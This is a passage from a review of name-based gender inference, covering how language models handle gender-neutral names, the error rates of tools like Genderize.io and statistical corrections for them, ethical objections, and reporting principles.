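| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Mixtral | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| BERT (trained on such names) | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 93.0 |

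Llama 2 labeled almost every name neutral, so it was right about a third of the time overall. Three of the other four models nearly always assigned a gender. You et al. conclude that language models handle neutral names badly.

The test itself probably explains part of the failure. The instructions told the models to answer "female" if a name is predominantly associated with females. But the researchers labelled names by their 10% rule, which can count a name that is 88% female as neutral, so a model that followed the instructions would be marked wrong on that name. BERT had learned the 10% rule from its training examples. How much of the gap this explains depends on how many of the neutral names leaned strongly toward one gender. A fairer test would use neutral names that are close to an even split.

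*ProText*, a newer benchmark, tests how models write about people. It has 640 short texts by 100 writers in Ireland, India and the United States. In 200 of them, the main person has a name, which the writers picked from the benchmark's hand-sorted lists of 50 masculine, 50 feminine and 50 neutral names. Masculine names appear in 40 of these texts, feminine names in 40 and neutral names in 120. The other 440 texts refer to the person by a job, a title or a family relationship.

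In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text as journalism and again as humour. The researchers checked for *gendering*, which means adding "he" or "she" where the original had "they" or no pronoun, and *misgendering*, which means changing a gender that the original gave. When the original said "he" or "she", errors were rare (under 5%). When it didn't, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. For neutral words, they added "he" more often than "she". Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found the same bias towards "he" in human readers.

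These results are only indirect evidence about names. The result for neutral words combines names with jobs and other terms, and the models added gender less often to names and jobs than to titles and family terms. The texts also differ in ways besides the name, so the rest of the story may have prompted the pronoun. In one case, GPT-4o turned "Eli Thompson finished cooking dinner for the husband" into a story about Eli and "her husband", evidently inferring Eli's gender from the husband.

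*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how feminine or masculine a model's internal representation of a name is, including for ambiguous names, and found that names and occupations affect each other. A model may therefore read Jordan as a man on an engineer's résumé and as a woman on a nurse's. A name that is neutral on its own should be tested again in the text where it will appear.

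### What common American names leave out

Results for Jacob and Emily may not hold for other names. Eloundou and colleagues repeated their gender comparison within four racial groups and found that harmful gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones. A test of only the study's 30 most common names would have missed this difference.

The low figure for Asian-sounding names may reflect the model's failure to recognise their gender rather than more equal treatment of those users. The women's list includes Ling, Xiao and Ying, and the men's includes Cheng, Jun and Lei, all written without characters or tone marks. The tests on Chinese names showed that models often can't infer gender from such names. If the model doesn't recognise Xiao as a woman's name, it can't apply a stereotype about women, and the test will find little bias.

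Testing in other languages also takes more work. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* used Genderize.io and NamSor to label the gender of names that language models produced. The two services disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones, so the researchers used Iran's official name register to settle disagreements. If they had relied on the two services alone, part of the measured bias could have been labelling error.

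*Nichelle and Nancy* also acknowledges that its use of birth records limits what it can find out about fairness towards transgender and non-binary people.

### Checking what the model read

The simplest check is to ask the model what gender it associates with each name. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* did this with three wordings of the question and took the majority answer. The only options were "man" and "woman", which is enough to confirm that a model associates Mary with women, but confirming that it treats Riley as neutral also requires an "unknown" option.

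Stories written by a language model can reveal what gender it assumes when nobody asks, which a direct question may not. Gadhia and colleagues used a second model to classify such stories. Counting pronouns would have been simpler, but 15.9% of the stories used to check the method were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

Researchers can also check a result by replacing the name with a stated gender. Eloundou and colleagues compared answers to users whose profile said "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with answers to those whose profile said only "I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, the harm ratings correlated at 0.98 with those from the name test, so the same tasks showed the most bias under both methods.

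The ratings were lower with stated gender, but this doesn't show that names cause more bias. The name test compared women with men, while the profile test compared women with users of no stated gender. If the model treats those users as something between women and men, the gap in the profile test will be smaller even if names and statements have the same effect. In the hiring experiment, stated gender had the larger effect for Mistral and the smallest Llama 2, whose pay differences were about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names.

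*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) separated the two signals more carefully. It gave five models 18,714 descriptions of emergency patients, based on real hospital visits but with invented first names, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Most descriptions came in pairs that differed only in the patient's name and stated gender. Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of these pairs, compared with 0.4% when given identical text twice, so chance explains very little of the difference.

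When DeepSeek V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. For Gemini the ratio was 1.34. When Young and Matthews changed the stated gender but kept the name the same, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, but Gemini's fell to 1.00, so Gemini favoured one gender only when the name changed too. Swapping names and changing the stated gender are therefore not interchangeable, and the difference between them varies by model.

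Whether to signal gender with names or pronouns depends on the research question. Pronouns after a neutral name isolate the effect of gender better, while gendered names are closer to real applications, in which people seldom state their gender.

Results also depend on where the name appears and how the question is asked. Eloundou and colleagues found that harm ratings were about twice as high when ChatGPT had the name from its stored memory as when the name came from the user's instructions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that compared names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether the models rated applicants one by one or ranked them against each other made about as much difference as the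 names did.

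## What uneven errors do to gender statistics, and when not to infer

Gender statistics describe real people, who can be mislabelled, unlike the invented job candidates in tests of language models. *The Legibility Gap* notes that the patent offices of the United States and the United Kingdom use inventors' names to work out how many are women. If a program gets a few per cent of people wrong, the damage depends on who those people are.

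### Who gets the wrong label

The best evidence comes from the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, because the 19,924 social science authors who took part stated their own gender. The researchers took each author's name from Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and ran it through four programs. They counted a label as wrong if it differed from the author's own answer.

Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, mislabelled 4.6% of the authors. The *gender* package for R did slightly better, at 4.4%. Genderize.io was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, or roughly 7% of women and 2% of men. It was wrong about every non-binary scholar. It was also wrong about 57% of transgender scholars, but 92% of those it mislabelled are also non-binary. These figures imply an error rate of about 10% for transgender women and men, based on fewer than 50 people.

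The gap was largest among Chinese authors, whose names often lose their gender cue when written in Latin letters. Genderize.io mislabelled 43% of the Chinese women and 13% of the Chinese men. The published figures imply that Chinese authors made up about 5% of the people analysed and about a third of the errors.

Other Asian groups had different patterns. Women made up 88% of the misclassified Vietnamese authors and 76% of the Chinese ones, but only 46% of the Japanese ones. A single correction for "Asian names" would therefore push the estimates for some of these groups in the wrong direction.

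Some gaps are harder to explain. Among people who had changed their first name, Genderize.io mislabelled 9% of women and 1% of men. Cisgender people with disabilities got a wrong label 60% more often than cisgender people without them, and Lockhart and colleagues call for qualitative research to explain this difference.

### Names without a label

Lockhart and colleagues left out anyone whose name returned no label. The 4.6% is therefore a misclassification rate, and the total error, which also counts missing labels, must be higher.

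The paper's sample sizes give a rough idea of how much higher. Its analysis of race included 18,799 people who had stated a gender, but its analysis of gender included only 18,346, so at least 453 people must have stated a gender and received no label. Counting them as errors raises the rate from 4.6% to at least 6.9%. It also lowers the ratio between the sexes' error rates from 3.5 to about 2, because missing labels were about equally common among women and men.

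The gender analysis had 16% fewer Chinese authors than the race analysis (968 against 1,157), but only 3% fewer white authors. Some of the missing authors had not stated a gender, but most of the missing Chinese authors probably had names that Genderize.io could not label.

### How two error rates distort a share

Suppose a researcher wants to know the share of women in a group, and that everyone in it gets a label. Let s be the true share of women, a the proportion of women whom the program labels as men, and b the proportion of men whom it labels as women. The people it labels as women are the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong:

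observed share = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

With the survey's rates for Chinese authors, a is 0.43 and b is 0.13. If 40% of a group are women, the observed share is 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.306, or 30.6%. With the rates for the whole survey (about 7% and 2%), it would be about 38%.

The table applies the Chinese rates to other groups.

| True share of women | Observed share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 13.0% |
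| 20% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 30.6% |
| 60% | 39.4% |
| 80% | 48.2% |
| 100% | 57.0% |

The two kinds of error cancel out when about 23% of the group are women. Below that, the program overcounts women. It misclassifies a far larger share of women than of men, but there are so many more men that it misclassifies more of them in total.

The errors also shrink differences between the observed shares. If the share of women among Chinese authors doubled from 20% to 40%, the observed share would rise by only 8.8 points.

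Uneven errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 40% of the authors in each of two fields are women, and that half the authors in the first field are Chinese and none in the second. The survey's figures imply error rates of about 4% for women and 1% for men among non-Chinese authors. The first field would appear to be about 35% women and the second about 39%. A researcher might look for reasons why the first field was less welcoming to women, when the gap came only from errors in classifying names.

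### Working back to the true share

Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula around:

s = (observed share − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the example, this gives (0.306 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.43 − 0.13) = 0.176 / 0.44 = 0.40, the true share. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978), among others.

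The correction can give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) shows that the result is negative whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate, which here is b. With the Chinese rates, an observed share below 13% gives a negative number of women, and one above 57% gives a number larger than the whole group. Such a result means that the group is very small or that the error rates do not apply to it.

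Dividing by 0.44 also more than doubles any error in the observed share, so a margin of error of 3 points either way becomes about 7.

Using error rates measured on another group is a bigger risk. If the program mislabels only 35% of the women in a new group of Chinese authors, rather than 43%, and the observed share of women is again 30.6%, the true share is about 34%. Correcting with the survey's rates gives 40%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

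The survey's error rates might not fit another population. Only 14% of the authors answered, and all of them had published in English-language journals in sociology, economics or communication. Chinese authors in that group may use Western first names more often than, say, chemists in China do. Lockhart and colleagues think their subgroup rates will carry over better than the overall 4.6%, which depends on the mix of people surveyed.

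Correcting for a group's average error rate can still mislead, even if the average is right, when errors vary within the group. Lockhart and colleagues raise this objection to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022), which corrects for the high rate at which programs mislabel Black authors by assuming that the rate is the same for all of them. In the survey, the rate varied with parents' education, so the corrected data could still distort a study of class.

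### Checking a random sample

A safer method is to find out the gender of a random sample from the group itself. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* explains the approach, which statisticians call debiasing. For a share of women, the simplest version is:

corrected share = share labelled women among the people not checked − (share labelled women in the sample − share of women in the sample)

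Suppose the program labels 30.6% of the unchecked authors as women. In a random sample of 400 checked authors, it labels 31% as women, but 41% are women. The program's figure is 10 points too low in the sample, so the corrected share for the unchecked authors is 40.6%.

If the researcher draws the sample at random, this gives the right answer on average however poor the labels are, although better labels make the answer more precise. Volunteers are not a random sample, and a survey that 14% of people answer can be treated as one only if those who answer resemble those who do not. A checked sample can also show how many people are non-binary, which a name list cannot.

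The paper tests the method on the incomes of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920, treating their recorded gender as unknown. The classifier labelled 81% of them correctly. It rarely labelled a man as a woman, but it labelled 32.8% of the women as men. Those women lowered the average income of the supposed men, so the pay gap looked smaller than it was. In the recorded data, women earned about 44% as much as men, but with the classifier's labels the figure was 49% (gaps of 0.822 and 0.713 on a logarithmic scale).

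The researchers then used the recorded gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers to correct the estimate. The corrected gap was 0.814, almost exactly the true value. Including the name-based labels made the margin of error 36% narrower than using those 326 taxpayers alone.

### Dropping names, forcing labels and adding up probabilities

Without a checked sample, the result depends on how a researcher treats neutral names. Three treatments are common, and an invented group of 400 people shows how they differ. The group has 100 women called Mary, 200 men called John and 100 people called Leslie, 75 of them women. Every woman earns 80 and every man earns 100.

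| Treatment of the Leslies | Share of women | Pay gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True figures | 43.8% | 20.0 |
| Drop them | 33.3% | 20.0 |
| Label them all women | 50.0% | 17.5 |
| Count each as 0.75 of a woman and 0.25 of a man | 43.8% | 16.2 |

Adding up each person's probability of being a woman gives the right share of women but the least accurate pay gap. Dropping the people named Leslie makes the share of women badly wrong. It gives the right pay gap, but only because the Leslies earn the same as other people of their sex.

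The distortion from dropping names is usually smaller in real data. Van Buskirk and colleagues estimated the share of men among the language-processing researchers in one of their test sets, where the true figure was 72.7%. Using everyone with a label gave 73.2%, and using only people with clearly gendered, well-documented names gave 74.5%. The second estimate was further off because 85% of the men had such names but only 78% of the women did, so keeping only those names removed a larger share of the women.

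*The gender gap in science*, published in 2018, dropped about 9% of its authors (3.7 million) under a 95% rule. The study argues that this did not bias the ratio of women to men, because the dropped names were almost evenly split on average (a score of 0.47, where 0.5 is an even split). But dropping people leaves the ratio unchanged only if the dropped group has the same share of women as the people who remain. If 35% of the remaining authors and 47% of the dropped authors were women, the estimate would be about one percentage point too low. The actual bias was probably smaller, since neutral names lean male in a mostly male field.

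The bias can be much larger for a single country. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) could not label about half of the authors from mainland China, South Korea and Taiwan, compared with about 17% of first authors overall. A figure for women in those countries therefore covers only the roughly half of authors whose names could be classified.

Assigning a gender to every name keeps everyone in the data, but it requires choosing a cut-off. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* shifts its cut-offs slightly so that men and women are about equally likely to be mislabelled.

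A program that mislabels men and women at the same rate can still give the wrong totals. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that an estimate of a group's gender make-up is unbiased only if the program makes the same number of errors in each direction. Suppose a group has 700 men and 300 women and the program mislabels 4% of each. It counts 28 men as women and 12 women as men, so it reports 316 women instead of 300. The error rates and the numbers of errors can both be equal only if the group has as many men as women or the program makes no errors.

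Kozlowski (2021), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, recommends adding up probabilities to estimate the race of US authors from their names. Requiring a 90% probability undercounted Black authors, and moving the cut-off did not solve the problem. In US records, 92% of people named Washington are Black, but few surnames are that distinctive. Only 17% of people named Lee are Black, so a 90% cut-off counts no Black authors named Lee, while adding up probabilities counts 17 for every 100 authors with that name.

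Totals inferred from names are right only if the name records describe the people being counted. The US census gives a combined figure of 8.2% Asian for surnames missing from its list, but Kozlowski estimates that 24.5% of the US authors in Web of Science are Asian. Using the census figure for unlisted names would therefore undercount Asian authors. Kozlowski recommends using the average of one's own data instead.

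Probabilities also work poorly for comparing outcomes, as the pay gap in the table shows. Each of the 25 men called Leslie counts as three-quarters of a woman, so their higher pay raises the estimated average for women. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes the same effect in lending. If Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than similar white applicants, weighting by probabilities must understate the gap. Forced labels can err in either direction. They shrank the pay gap in Stockholm, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) notes that they had exaggerated racial gaps in earlier lending studies.

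Knowing the usual direction of the error does not always help. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tests a method that estimates differences between racial groups from probabilities. Among Asian voters, the method put the gap between women's and men's party preferences at 9.4 points, compared with 5.2 based on voters' own answers. It was wrong because married women's surnames distort the probabilities for Asian women but not for men. Correcting for married names halved the error, from 4.2 points to 2.1, but also worsened an estimate for Black voters.

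Adding up probabilities is the best of the three treatments for counting women, provided that the records fit the group. None of the three is safe for comparing women's and men's pay or citations without a checked sample.

### Who benefits when readers go by names

Errors can also affect people's careers. Some researchers now add a citation diversity statement to their papers, a short section that reports the share of women among the authors they cite. A program estimates this share from first names. *The Legibility Gap* uses one observational study and two experiments to test whether this practice and a similar nudge help all women equally.

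For the first study, the team found 239 papers with such a statement, published between January 2020 and May 2024. It matched them with papers from the same journals that had no statement but were similar in field, team size, region and the first author's inferred gender. The final sample had 216 papers with a statement and 432 without, which together cited 40,719 references.

Women's names made up 30.8% of the cited authors in papers with a statement and 23.8% in the others. After the team adjusted for differences between the papers, the share of women's names was 7.1 points higher in papers with a statement, and the share of names that the program could not assign to a gender was 8.6 points lower. The share of men's names barely differed. In papers with a statement, the share of cited authors with English names was also 6.1 points higher, and the share with Chinese names was 3.2 points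 lower.

This study cannot show that the statements caused the difference, because researchers who write one probably cared about citing women already. It also cannot show that women with Chinese names lost citations, as the paper's summary suggests, because the unassigned names belong to both women and men in unknown proportions. The overall gain for women is more secure, since more than 80% of the missing unassigned names would have to be women's to cancel it.

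The experiments tested for causation using a pool the team built of 120 real academics, with equal numbers of women and men and of people from Western and Eastern countries. Each profile gave the person's first name in Latin letters, field, research interests, any titles and the university that awarded their latest degree, but not their gender.

The first experiment had 750 participants in the United States. Each saw 24 male and 6 female academics and chose six of them for a real Facebook advertisement. The researchers then told a random half what percentage of their choices were women, and gave the other half only information unrelated to gender. Everyone then chose a seventh academic.

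Of the 1,500 people recruited for the second experiment, 375 each from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, 1,443 finished. They chose from 20 men and 4 women, with one woman from each country. The table shows how many participants chose a woman as their last pick, without and then with the feedback on gender.

| Participants | Chose a Western woman | Chose an Eastern woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
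| United States | 10.8% → 21.1% | 8.2% → 10.8% |
| Germany and Italy | 7.8% → 25.3% | 9.2% → 11.5% |
| China and South Korea | 7.8% → 17.7% | 8.1% → 9.0% |

Because the feedback was randomly assigned, the experiments show that it led people to choose more Western women. It had no statistically significant effect on how many Eastern women they chose. The difference between the two effects was significant in both experiments, though only modestly in the first (p = .035).

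The experiments are weaker evidence that names were the reason for the gap. The researchers changed the feedback but not the names, so the Western and Eastern women also differed in their fields, degrees and titles. A general preference for Western academics is unlikely to explain the gap, since without feedback the participants in the second experiment chose Eastern women about as often as Western ones. A direct test would be to state the gender on some of the same profiles and see whether the gap closed.

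The team also tested whether people favoured women from their own country and found no significant effect. Chinese participants favoured Chinese women by an estimated 2.7 points, plus or minus about 4.7, so a moderate effect is still possible. The Chinese participants saw the names without Chinese characters, so the experiment did not test whether printing the characters would help.

### The case against inferring gender

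Gautam and colleagues argue that nobody should infer a real person's gender identity from a name. Part of their argument is that forcing a label on uninformative names and dropping those names both distort the result, and nobody can tell by how much without asking people their gender. They conclude that readers should not take seriously any results without a matching analysis of self-reported data.

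They accept research on which gender a language model associates with a name, and on how people perceive names. They find tests with imaginary people only marginally acceptable, because even these spread the idea that a name reveals a gender. They reject conclusions about real people that rest on names alone, such as estimates of the share of women among the authors in a field.

Inferring gender from names also raises ethical problems. A wrong label overrides what people say about themselves, and a system with two categories leaves out non-binary people. Lockhart and colleagues add that people find misgendering more harmful when an algorithm does it than when a person does.

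The harm can last because researchers reuse data. Gautam and colleagues point to published lists of computational linguists with a gender beside each name. Some entries have former names or wrong genders, and later studies have kept using the lists. Some of the linguists listed have spoken publicly about the harm.

More accurate tools do not resolve this objection. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) checked its labels for computer science faculty against a survey. The name-based tool was right about 98% of those who described themselves as women or men. The study's combined procedure, which added human judgement, was wrong about all 15 non-binary respondents. Human coders had recognised three of them as non-binary, but the procedure applied the name-based tool first, which had already labelled those three as women or men.

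Gautam and colleagues therefore end their questions for researchers by asking whether the work is still worth doing, and remind them that they can refuse to do it.

### The case for careful use

Van Buskirk and colleagues say their method measures how a culture genders names. They write that a person is "gendered female" to make clear that the label comes from other people. On this view, a label is not meant to describe anyone's identity, so a person's own answer cannot prove it wrong.

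This is a good defence of studies of perception, but it does not cover a statement like "27% of researchers in this field are women", which is about the researchers themselves. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* argues that the usual methods confuse the name that carries the signal with the person who bears it. It measures only how feminine or masculine each name is, so it can draw conclusions only about names.

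The second defence is that inferring gender from names has made hundreds of otherwise infeasible studies possible, as Van Buskirk and colleagues write. Their estimate of the share of men was half a percentage point from the true figure, which suggests that totals can be accurate even when some individual labels are wrong.

That example is weaker than it looks, because the "true" figure did not come from people reporting their own gender. Van Buskirk and colleagues also tested their method on a survey, but they left out the fewer than 1% of respondents who gave another identity or preferred not to answer.

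The strongest argument for inferring gender is that some pay and citation gaps would go unmeasured without it. Researchers cannot ask the taxpayers of 1920 their gender, and most living people do not answer surveys.

A random sample of people whose gender is known would settle much of the dispute about validity, because it would provide the error rate that Gautam and colleagues ask for, but it would not settle the ethical dispute. Researchers can reduce the harm by adding up probabilities and never storing or publishing a label for an individual, but the name-based total would still leave out non-binary people. That omission seems acceptable for the Stockholm tax register, but it is much harder to justify for a present-day professional association that could ask its members.

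### Five principles and what to report

Lockhart and colleagues take a position between these two. One of the three has used such tools in earlier research, and they recommend five principles:

1. Refuse when inference is not justified. Researchers are generally content not to guess sexuality or disability from names, even where the information would be useful.
2. Match the method to the question, and use names only to study how others see people.
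3. Build the inference for the population, with expert knowledge. In one Indonesian district, researchers could infer how religious families were from whether they chose Arabic, Javanese or Indonesian names, but their model would not work elsewhere.
4. Use only subgroups for which accuracy is high. A study of bias in publishing compared East Asian names with British ones, because names are a poor guide to whether an American is Black or white.
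5. Report only totals, and check their accuracy and bias on the population in question. An individual label used in a regression can mix up gender with nationality, disability or anything else that affects the errors.

A study that follows the fourth principle and keeps only the names it can classify well will drop many Chinese women. *The Legibility Gap* found that readers already tend to overlook these women. The study should therefore limit its conclusions to the groups it kept.

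Two recent studies report their gender labels well in a few words. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* sorts authors into "probably female", "probably male", "with unisex name" and "of unknown gender", which separates neutral names from unlisted ones. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) states that it labelled 16,446 of 17,772 authorships (92.54%) and that its labels are classifications of names, not observations of identity.

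*The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) used the software of Van Buskirk and colleagues and checked the labels of 100 authors whose name variants had given conflicting genders. Every label agreed with the evidence from the names, and the study concludes that its method does not materially distort the gender balance. But the check relied only on names, so a program that labelled every Chinese woman called Wei as a man could pass it.

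A study that infers gender from names should report:

- the name list or service, the date of use, the form in which the names went in, and the cut-offs
- whether the labels stand for how others see people or for how people describe themselves
- how many people got a label, had a neutral name, had an unlisted name or gave only initials, for each country or language group
- separate error rates for women and men, from a random sample of the same population whose members stated their gender, and the number of non-binary people in that sample
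- the main result under at least two treatments of neutral names, with a corrected share and its margin of error if the error rates are known
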